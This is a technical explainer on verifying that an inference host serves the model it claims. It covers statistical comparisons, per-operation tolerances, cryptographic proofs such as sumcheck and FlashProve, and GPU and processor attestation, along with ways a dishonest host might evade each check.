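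The honest run with Hugging Face's software had a worse average score than the run with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to count as harmless and left the Hugging Face run out of the main baseline. They note that the user ultimately has to decide which differences to accept, so the threshold is partly a policy choice. As a simpler way to set it, they suggest that the verifier keep one reference setup, make a small deliberate change, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and flag only hosts that deviate by more than this change does.

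A rare fault can also be lost in an average. In another test, the sampler worked correctly 99% of the time and picked at random between the two most likely tokens the other 1%. The average score did not reveal this bug against the pooled baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, so that only the most extreme gaps counted, and detection became perfect at 10,000 tokens. Since these statistics come from the same logits, a verifier can compute several of them with little extra computation.

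To use Token-DiFR, the verifier needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The host has to accept a seed with each request and disclose how its sampler turns the seed into draws. vLLM already does both. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. They expect the same approach to work if the host records how it arrived at each token.

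### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

When the verifier's token matches the host's, Token-DiFR does not show how close the underlying numbers were. The host can provide more evidence by sending some of the activations, which are the values the network computes on the way to its logits. A single layer often produces more than 4,000 activations per token, so sending all of them would be impractical.

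Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses these values into a short fingerprint. The host and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which turns the thousands of activations into, for example, eight weighted sums. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so if two sets of activations are far apart, their fingerprints usually are too. The verifier computes its own fingerprint for the same text and measures its distance from the host's.

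Fingerprints from two tokens detected 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997, while Token-DiFR needed more than 300 tokens to reach that level. The sampling seeds don't need to match, because the fingerprint doesn't depend on which token the sampler picks.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, keeps the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, along with their positions, and encodes them compactly as a polynomial. It uses one threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues report that this threshold fails to detect changes as small as quantization. They therefore calibrated TOPLOC separately for each model, then compared how much data TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR needed to reach an AUC of 0.999 when detecting intermediate results reduced to 8 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the host on an A100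 and the verifier on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

A verifier can also compare log-probabilities, which most serving programs can already return. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes how the company Inference.net checks the operators in its network of up to 10,000 GPUs, which anyone with a GPU can join. For every token in a reply, the operator returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which takes about 25 to 31 bytes for a list of 20. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recomputes the log-probabilities there, and keeps the tokens that appear on both lists. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of log-probabilities and converts it into a *p*-value.

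The company tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. Honest operators on two types of GPU got *p*-values above 0.999. Operators who secretly ran an 8-bit version got about 0.150, and those who ran a smaller model got about 0.006. The company accepts *p*-values of 0.95 or higher.

The *p*-value serves here as a similarity score, which is an unusual use. If the two sets were independent samples from the same model, *p*-values for honest operators would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.95 would reject about 95% of those operators. Here the two sets are nearly the same numbers, computed for the same tokens in the same context, so honest operators get *p*-values close to 1. The cutoff therefore has to come from honest runs, as in DiFR, and a cutoff of 0.95 does not mean 95% confidence that the operator is honest.

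Activation fingerprints and log-probabilities can show that a text is consistent with the model, but even with more data they can't show that the model generated it. Suppose the bank's host writes a reply by hand that recommends an expensive insurance policy, then runs it through the approved model in one prefill pass and records the activations. The verifier repeats that pass on the same text, so the fingerprints match, although the model might never have written the recommendation itself.

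The test results for Activation-DiFR also show this limit. On the stricter AUC measure, the fingerprints were almost no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or temperature, even with 16 tokens. Token-DiFR would detect the insurance recommendation if the recommendation contained enough tokens that the model would not have picked with the agreed seed.

Singh argues that LOGIC catches an operator who processes the prompt with the right model but generates the reply with a cheaper one. This is true if the operator reports the cheaper model's log-probabilities, but the operator could instead run the finished reply through the right model and report that model's log-probabilities. Singh also claims that TOPLOC checks only the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues describe it as covering the generated text as well.

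Karvonen and colleagues think that fingerprints still remove most of the motive for substitution, because the host has to run the expensive model anyway. This argument applies best to a host that wants to save money, though some savings might remain because prefill is several times faster than decoding. The extra cost would do little to deter a host that wants to change what the customer reads.

### Tolerances for single operations

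A verifier can also set a tolerance for each operation inside the model. For example, Freivalds' check of a matrix product must allow for the small gap that rounding leaves between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) set the tolerance at three times the largest gap they measured over repeated correct runs on the same GPU.

For products in a 16-bit format, the tolerance was 0.000606. A correct product had a gap of 0.000306 and passed. A product computed in an 8-bit format had a gap of 0.00158, and one with a single flipped bit had a gap of 0.00201, so the check rejected both. Because the tolerance includes a safety factor of three, the largest gap in the calibration runs must have been about 0.0002. Without that factor, the check would have rejected the correct product.

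*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to every operation in a network and uses two kinds of tolerance. The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, each addition introduces a relative error of at most *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The worst possible error in adding *n* numbers is roughly (*n* − 1)·*u* times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.024.

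The worst case assumes that all the rounding errors push in the same direction. In practice they partly cancel, so a probabilistic bound can replace *n* − 1 with about four times its square root. This reduces the limit in the example to about 0.0015, and the true error stays below it with at least 99.93% probability. Neither bound depends on the type of GPU, as long as the GPU follows the standard rounding rules.

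The second kind of tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation differed between GPU types, and multiplied the largest differences by three to set the thresholds. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

TAO uses these tolerances to settle disputes. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, input and output, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time. If the bank reruns the request on its own hardware and finds too large a difference, the host splits the computation into two parts and commits to the values passing between them. The bank finds the first part whose output differs too much, and the host splits that part again. With Qwen3-8B, 13 rounds narrow the dispute to a single operation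 on inputs both sides accept.

If the host's output for that operation is outside the theoretical bound, the host loses. If it is within the bound, a committee reruns the operation and votes, using the tighter measured thresholds. This requires most of the committee to be honest, but each member needs only enough computing power for one operation. For Qwen3-8B, the challenger needs between half and all of the computation of a forward pass to find the disputed operation.

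When there is no dispute, the overhead is small. The settings TAO requires added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. However, both runs in that comparison used FP32, and most hosts use 16-bit formats, which need about half as much memory and time.

A tolerance also lets a dishonest host make small changes without being detected. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attack that makes many small changes to a model's intermediate values, meant to switch its next token while keeping every operation within its limit. Under the worst-case bounds, the attack succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, depending on how likely the target token was to begin with. The success rate fell to at most 2.4% under the probabilistic bounds and to zero under the measured thresholds, which also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs.

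This is good evidence that the measured thresholds leave attackers little room, but a cleverer attack might do better. The comparison cannot detect deviations within the tolerance, so it limits their size but does not rule them out.

### When the verifier sees only text

Many customers receive neither a seed nor log-probabilities, so they can learn very little from a single reply. They can still collect many replies and test whether these follow the same distribution as replies from a trusted copy of the model.

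In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send each prompt several times to both the service and the trusted copy. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service at 13, and one from each at 11. The distance between the two models is then 12 + 13 − 2 × 11 = 3. If the service runs the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

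To judge whether a distance of 3 is large, the verifier can repeatedly shuffle the replies at random between the two groups and recompute the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 3 or more, the verifier concludes that the models differ. An honest service will fail this test about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with quantized weights and on models whose text carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes it recognisable later. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It could also detect brief fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

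They then audited 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven failed, whereas one or two would have been expected to fail by chance if all 31 had been honest. Some services' outputs were further from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's outputs would have been.

The same kind of test did worse in a 2025 audit of model substitution, where Cai and colleagues applied it to quantized versions of smaller models. It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest service. Gao and colleagues had included changes that are easier to detect, such as 4-bit weights and watermarks, which may explain part of the difference.

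Cai and colleagues found other text-based methods even weaker. They trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit version, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the level of chance. Similar classifiers reach about 98% when the replies come from entirely different models. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. Models often name their family correctly, but they gave their size or quantization level correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt can make them give another model's name.

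A dishonest host can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. This weakens the test by Gao and colleagues, because the distance shrinks with the square of the share of substituted replies. If the cheaper model writes a fifth of the replies, the distance of 3 in the example falls to 3 × 0.2², or 0.12. The customer then needs far more replies to distinguish that distance from chance. A host might also recognise an audit by its repeated prompts and use the right model to answer them.

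*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be harder to recognise. The customer sends each prompt to the service only once, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. The customer then uses a trusted copy of the model to generate more replies to the same prompt, typically 100. The customer scores each reply, including the service's, based on how high its tokens rank in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, and notes where the service's reply falls among the others. If it scores higher than 37 of the 100, for example, its position is 0.37.

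If the service runs the right model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If its replies contain too many unlikely tokens, too many positions will be near one end. In experiments with quantization, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and substituted models, this test detected more changes than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of requests. It also did so when the host mixed two models. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the test could not reliably detect 8-bit quantization, which Token-DiFR detects within a few thousand tokens.

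For a model that works as an agent, the customer can compare actions instead of wording. *AgentProv* (2026) presents the service with a fixed set of situations, records which tool the model chooses in each, and tests whether the choices follow the same distribution as those of a reference model. Each situation has only a few options, so the customer can compare how often the models choose each one, and with enough samples will detect any difference. The test would not detect a change that affects only the wording of replies.

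The comparison of Kimi K2 vendors also relied on tool calls. Its statistics are too coarse to distinguish a cheaper model from a mistake in the software that formats those calls.

Karvonen and colleagues had the same problem when they audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They requested replies at a temperature of 0, where the random draws have no effect, so they could use Token-DiFR without a seed. For comparison, they scored their own runs of the model at full precision and with several kinds of quantization.

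Groq's score fell between those of the full-precision model and a version with 8-bit intermediate results, which fits the near-full precision it advertises. Silicon Flow's score was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers found from the replies that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older template for arranging messages, with an older system prompt. The older template and prompt probably explain much of the difference, and they don't mean that either service had substituted a cheaper model.

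An audit at temperature 0 is good at finding accidental errors like these. It offers less protection against a dishonest host, which could use the right model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for all others.

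## Proving a computation cryptographically

Every comparison so far needs a trusted copy of the model, or at least replies from one. The bank has neither if its host keeps the weights secret, but the host can instead prove its computation cryptographically. The host publishes a commitment to its weights once, then attaches to each reply a proof that a model with those weights produces that reply from that prompt. The bank can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights or running the model.

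### What the proof has to guarantee

Cryptographers judge such a system by these properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

A proof is formally zero-knowledge if someone who doesn't know the weights could write a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one. Being able to forge such a record doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the forger can choose the verifier's random challenges in advance, which a prover in a real exchange can't do.

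According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), checking a proof from FlashProve, the system that Anthropic published in November 2026, must also take far less work than the computation behind it. Otherwise the bank would need a data centre to check its host.

### Committing to the weights and writing the model as arithmetic

A host can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of the file that contains them, but a verifier needs the whole file to check the hash. A polynomial commitment also binds the host to its weights, and it lets the host reveal a single number computed from all of them, with a short proof that the number is correct. The verifier needs only one such number for each weight matrix.

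These proofs work in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. Results that reach *p* wrap around, as hours do on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses *p* = 2,130,706,433. Floating-point numbers don't fit this arithmetic, so the host first converts the model to an integer version, much as tritify does.

A dishonest host could exploit wrapping. With a prime of 101, it could pass off 4 as the sum of 60 and 45, because 105 wraps around to 4. Solberg therefore works out a limit on the result of every operation in the model. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below 2²⁹, or about 537 million, safely under the prime Solberg uses.

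The verifier uses the remainder to check rounding. To divide 150 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, the host adds 8 to 150 and states that 158 = 16 × 9 + 14. The verifier checks the equation and checks that the remainder is between 0 and 15, which leaves 9 as the only possible answer. If the verifier accepted a remainder of 30, the host could claim 8 instead.

### Sumcheck on a small matrix product

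Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication. With Freivalds' check, the verifier would not have to do the multiplication but would still have to read both matrices. With the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, the verifier does not have to do either.

Suppose the host again claims that the matrices from the earlier example, *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], have the product *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], whose last entry should be 50. Let the prime be 1,009, so that no number in the example wraps around.

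The protocol turns each matrix into a formula that also has values between and beyond its entries. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. For *A*, the formula is

*a*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)·1 + (1 − *x*)*y*·2 + *x*(1 − *y*)·3 + *xy*·4

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries. The formulas *b* and *c* do the same for *B* and *C*. If *C* really is the product, then for every *x* and *y*

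*c*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*, 0)·*b*(0, *y*) + *a*(*x*, 1)·*b*(1, *y*)

The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The verifier draws *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. The host's false matrix gives *c*(3, 2) = 127, whereas the true product would give 121.
2. The host has to show that the sum on the right is 127. It sends a polynomial *g*(*t*), which it claims is *a*(3, *t*)·*b*(*t*, 2). The true polynomial is (7 + *t*)(7 + 2*t*) = 49 + 21*t* + 2*t*².
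3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals 127. The true polynomial gives 49 + 72 = 121, so the host must send something else, such as 52 + 21*t* + 2*t*², which gives 52 + 75 = 127.
4. The verifier draws *t* = 5. The host's polynomial gives 207. But *a*(3, 5) = 12 and *b*(5, 2) = 17, and their product is 204, so the verifier rejects.

However the host chooses its false polynomial, the last draw fails to expose it with probability at most 2/1,009, because two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of *t*. The host could also escape detection if *x* or *y*, drawn at the start, is 0, because the false entry then has no effect on *c*(*x*, *y*). Solberg draws the challenges from a larger field, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes the chance of escaping either way negligible.

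For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the sum has 4,096 terms instead of two, so each term can be numbered with twelve binary digits. In each round the host sends one quadratic polynomial, and the verifier replaces one digit with a random number, which halves the number of terms. After twelve rounds, the host has sent 36 numbers and a single product is left. Freivalds' check would have needed all 33.5 million entries of *A* and *B*.

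The verifier must still learn the two factors of that last product, 12 and 17 in the example. If *B* holds the model's weights, the host opens its commitment at the point (5, 2) and proves that the value there is 17. *A* holds the layer's input, which an earlier step of the model produced, so *a*(3, 5) = 12 is a new claim about that step, and the verifier checks it in the same way. The checks continue backwards from the logits to the prompt, which the bank already has.

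### Softmax and other steps that need a table

Some steps in a language model involve more than adding and multiplying. Attention uses softmax, which takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. An exponential is awkward to write as a polynomial, so the host and verifier agree on a table of permitted inputs and their outputs. The host then proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

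Suppose for simplicity that the table contains only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the host has looked up 2, 2 and 3. The host declares how often it used each entry, and the verifier draws a random *Z* to test whether

1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3) = 0/(*Z* − 1) + 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3)

If the host had used 7, the left side would include 1/(*Z* − 7), and no declared counts could make the two sides agree except at a few values of *Z*. For a table of pairs, the verifier combines each input with its output into one value, using another random number. The host proves the sums with sumcheck, so the verifier doesn't have to add up the terms.

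This test, called LogUp, also has a wrapping problem. A host that used the forbidden 7 exactly *p* times would add *p* copies of 1/(*Z* − 7), which sum to zero modulo *p*, so the test would miss them. This matters in practice because a run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than Solberg's prime of about two billion. Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

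For softmax, Sable subtracts each score from the largest one and uses a table to look up the exponential for the difference. The table has no entries for negative differences, so a host that understated the largest score would find no entry for the true one. Another check shows that the claimed maximum is one of the actual scores. The host proves its choice of token similarly, by showing that no other logit is higher. If the reply uses random sampling, the proof also covers the draw, which comes from a fixed seed.

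*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 16-bit inputs for these steps and divides the proof by layer, with a separate set of equations for each. A single proof for GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters, would need more than a billion equations. Dividing the proof means the host needs much less memory at any one time, and a chain of hashes ties each layer's output to the next layer's input.

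### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has to answer every message with a random number, called a challenge, which would be impractical for a bank with thousands of replies to check. The Fiat–Shamir method lets the host compute each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent up to that point, and the bank later recomputes the hashes. In the small example, the host would get *x* and *y* from a hash that covers *C*. If it then changed *C* to suit those values, the hash would give different values of *x* and *y*.

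The host can still try false matrices in private until one passes. With a prime of 1,009, a few hundred attempts would probably be enough. Real systems make the chance of success so small that retrying is hopeless. For Sable, Solberg puts the error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round.

The proof may still reveal secret information. The polynomial 49 + 21*t* + 2*t*² depends on the entries of *B*, and a verifier who collected enough such polynomials could solve for those entries. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks to prevent this. Sable doesn't use masks, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs together would reveal the weights, so he recommends Sable for auditing models whose weights are already public.

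### What proofs cost, from zkLLM to FlashProve

According to Solberg, zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups in 2024 and proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives zkLLM's proving time for the smaller Llama-2-7B as 388.3 seconds. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents an alternative that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one forward pass of the same model, but its guarantees are not identical.

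FlashProve is much faster than zkLLM. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 17 billion, and the prover handles only those.

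The host first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. The bank downloads this 6.5-megabyte commitment, and then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the host has to make a new commitment.

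Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed for the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing. Decoding is slower, so the overhead would be smaller relative to the time needed to generate a long reply. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token after a long text. Checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference in speed.

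According to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable ran its benchmarks on one H100 and labels them alpha results. It describes its 16,000-token window and its use of integers for matrix multiplication as temporary limits. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

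Sable, also from November 2026, proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 44 tokens per second. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model and costs about 6.4 cents. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes.

At these speeds, requiring a proof before releasing a reply would be practical only where the user can wait. A FlashProve batch of 24 full requests contains 24,576 tokens and takes nearly four minutes to prove. If the proofs in a batch finish together, a customer asking about a mortgage would wait that long for the reply. The host could send the reply immediately and the proof later, but the bank would then learn of a substitution only after the customer had read the answer.

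Anthropic used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. However, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and the prover itself has no formal proof. A host could also leak information about its weights through the time it takes to generate a proof, a risk that Anthropic didn't address in this version. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system at present.

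### The proved model and the served model

FlashProve's strictest check proves that each checked token is the highest-scoring one under an integer version of the model, given the text before it. The context can't exceed 1,024 tokens. The check doesn't cover random sampling, which ordinary servers usually use. Those servers also run the model with floating-point numbers rather than integers.

Ticong reports a test in which 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point serving were scored against the integer model, without generating full proofs. None of the replies matched the integer model's top token at every position. A check that required an exact match would have rejected all 192, even though nobody had substituted another model.

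The result is unsurprising given how often the two versions' outputs differ. Solberg cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If these differences were independent, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout, even at the lower rate.

One solution is to serve the integer model itself, which need not be slow. Solberg's integer server decodes a single request as fast as an 8-bit floating-point server, and runs at 79% of its speed with 32 requests. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the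 originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These models are usable, but an evaluator who approved the original would have to test the integer version too.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the model was converted to integers well. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes early experiments in which limiting some of TinyLlama's internal values to 12 bits made the model produce nonsense. A sound proof of that run would have shown only that the committed model produced the nonsense. Using about 24 bits for those values fixed the problem.

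Another solution is to relax the check, as FlashProve does with an optional policy that accepts some tokens the integer model did not rank first. Ticong points out that acceptance then depends on the chosen limits and doesn't establish how the host generated the text. Relaxing the check brings back the difficulty of choosing a tolerance, but the bank no longer needs a copy of the weights.

The bank should also check what a proof covers. Solberg observes that if the host cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes FlashProve's check. A host could give the correct monthly payment but remove a final sentence warning that the payment excludes insurance. Sable's proofs also cover the rule for when the reply stops, so they would expose the cut.

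The commitment is the reference, so it must come from somebody the bank trusts. If the host alone supplies it, the host can commit to a cheap model under the expensive model's name, and every proof will still be valid. For a model with published weights, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment. For a closed model, an evaluator with access to the weights would have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

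### Proving only a sample

A host can do less computation by proving only parts of a run that the verifier picks at random. Lim and Yong built such a system on the code of DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to prove every generated token of a reply. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The host commits to the values that pass between the chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It then proves the two chunks that connect to the prompt and the answer, and three drawn at random from the other 161.

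Proving the five chunks took 1,259 seconds on a server without GPUs, and checking them took 46.3 seconds. If exactly one of the 161 interior chunks is false, the random draw of three includes it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. Drawing 20 chunks raises this to 12.4%. If eight chunks are false, the probability that a draw of 20 includes at least one of them is about 66%.

If the host cheats in the same way every time, repeated audits can make detection likely. With three random chunks per run, the bank would have a 1.9% chance of catching the host in one audit, a 50% chance after 37 independent audits and a 95% chance after 160. But a gate is used to decide about a single reply, and a 1.9% chance of detection is almost useless for that.

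The Fiat–Shamir method is unsafe when the host proves only some chunks, because a hash of the sealed values determines which ones. A dishonest host can seal a false run, see which chunks are selected, and try again if they include a false one. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. At that speed, a host with a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding detection on each attempt would succeed in about three and a half hours on average. The random numbers should therefore come from the bank or a public source after the host has sealed the run, and the host should get only one seal per request.

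Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, samples the floating-point run that produced the reply, which also removes the need for an integer version. The server works as usual while additional software records its intermediate values. Afterwards, the host proves that randomly chosen operations are correct within a rounding tolerance. Each check starts from the inputs the server used, so small differences don't build up from layer to layer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving native floating-point arithmetic for training as well.

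Song also identifies a privacy problem with integer versions. If an honest host sometimes fails to produce a proof because rounding changed a token, the failure reveals something about values the host is supposed to keep secret. With a tolerance that fits the server's real arithmetic, an honest host should almost never fail to produce a proof.

By default, Song's method guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation, measured by work, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. If half are bad, each sample misses them with probability one half, so 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A host would almost certainly fail to evade detection even if it retried 2⁶⁴ times. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work.

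That threshold suits a customer who suspects the host of saving money by sending whole requests to a cheaper model, since almost every operation would then be wrong. It offers little protection against someone who changes one figure in a mortgage reply, because a single token is far below half, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The method is also still slow. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU, even with a less demanding security setting.

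Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the heavy mathematics. In their scheme, the host puts every internal value of the run into a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values along sampled paths through the network, together with the weights that connect them, so the verifier can check those few calculations directly. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes. CommitLLM, from researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, takes a related approach. The host of an open-weight model serves replies normally on its GPUs, makes commitments as it goes, and answers audits later.

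The savings come with weaker soundness. Anchuri and colleagues assume that the internal values of different models are far enough apart for a sample to distinguish them. This assumption is empirical, and it is more plausible when the whole model has been replaced than when a small edit targets one answer. Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so a host with a closed model would disclose a little of it with every audit.

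## Relying on hardware that reports what it runs

A host can avoid the extra computation that cryptographic proofs require if the bank trusts the maker of the host's chips. Some processors can produce an attestation, a signed report of which software a machine has loaded. The bank compares this report with published reference values. It doesn't need a copy of the weights or a second run, and the host can keep serving the ordinary floating-point model.

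### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation starts with a private key that the maker fuses into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system can read the key in an NVIDIA GPU. The company publishes little about the steps that follow, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed them for the H100 from patents, talks and experiments on the one open-source component:

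1. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip loads the first piece of changeable firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it.
2. The GPU hashes its firmware and security settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The GPU derives a new key for signing reports and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
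5. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, the measurements, and the versions of its driver and firmware.
6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions, and compares them with the ones in the report.

Without the nonce, a host could save a report, change the software, and send the old report whenever somebody asked.

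On the processor side, many servers use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a running hash of what the machine loads. Before each stage of the start-up runs, the stage before it hashes it and passes the hash to the TPM, which updates its value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Suppose a server loads its firmware, then its operating system, then vLLM. If somebody alters the operating system, the TPM's value changes at that stage and stays different. The altered system can send the TPM more hashes, but it cannot feasibly find ones that restore the expected value. The chain depends on the first piece of code, which no earlier stage can check.

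### One report for the processor and the GPU

A GPU's report doesn't cover the serving program, much of which runs on the server's main processor. A confidential virtual machine can protect that part. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the operator's software can ordinarily read its memory. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on separate keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.

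Intel (2026) describes a service that combines both kinds of evidence. A program in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. Intel's service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, which compares them with its reference values. Intel then returns one signed result, with a single pass-or-fail field for all the GPUs. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of a common format for such results, written by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

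The owner of a closed model can use a joint report to control which machines can run it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends giving the host only encrypted weights and having a key server release the decryption key only after the machine's report matches the reference. A machine with the wrong software therefore never gets a usable model. The check usually happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

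### Binding the weights to the report

The measurements described so far don't include the model. The virtual machine's measurements cover what it loads at launch, but the server reads the weights from disk later. COCOON is a GPU network with payments on the TON blockchain, and its *GPU Confidential Computing* lists model integrity among the things that GPU attestation does not prove.

Tinfoil (2026), which hosts models in confidential machines, describes its own solution, Modelwrap. The software downloads a specified version of a model, packs the files into a read-only disk image, and cuts the image into four-kilobyte blocks. It builds a Merkle tree over the blocks and publishes the root. Tinfoil then puts the root on the kernel command line, a list of settings the operating system receives when it starts. The processor measures that list along with the rest of the system, so changing the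 root would change the report.

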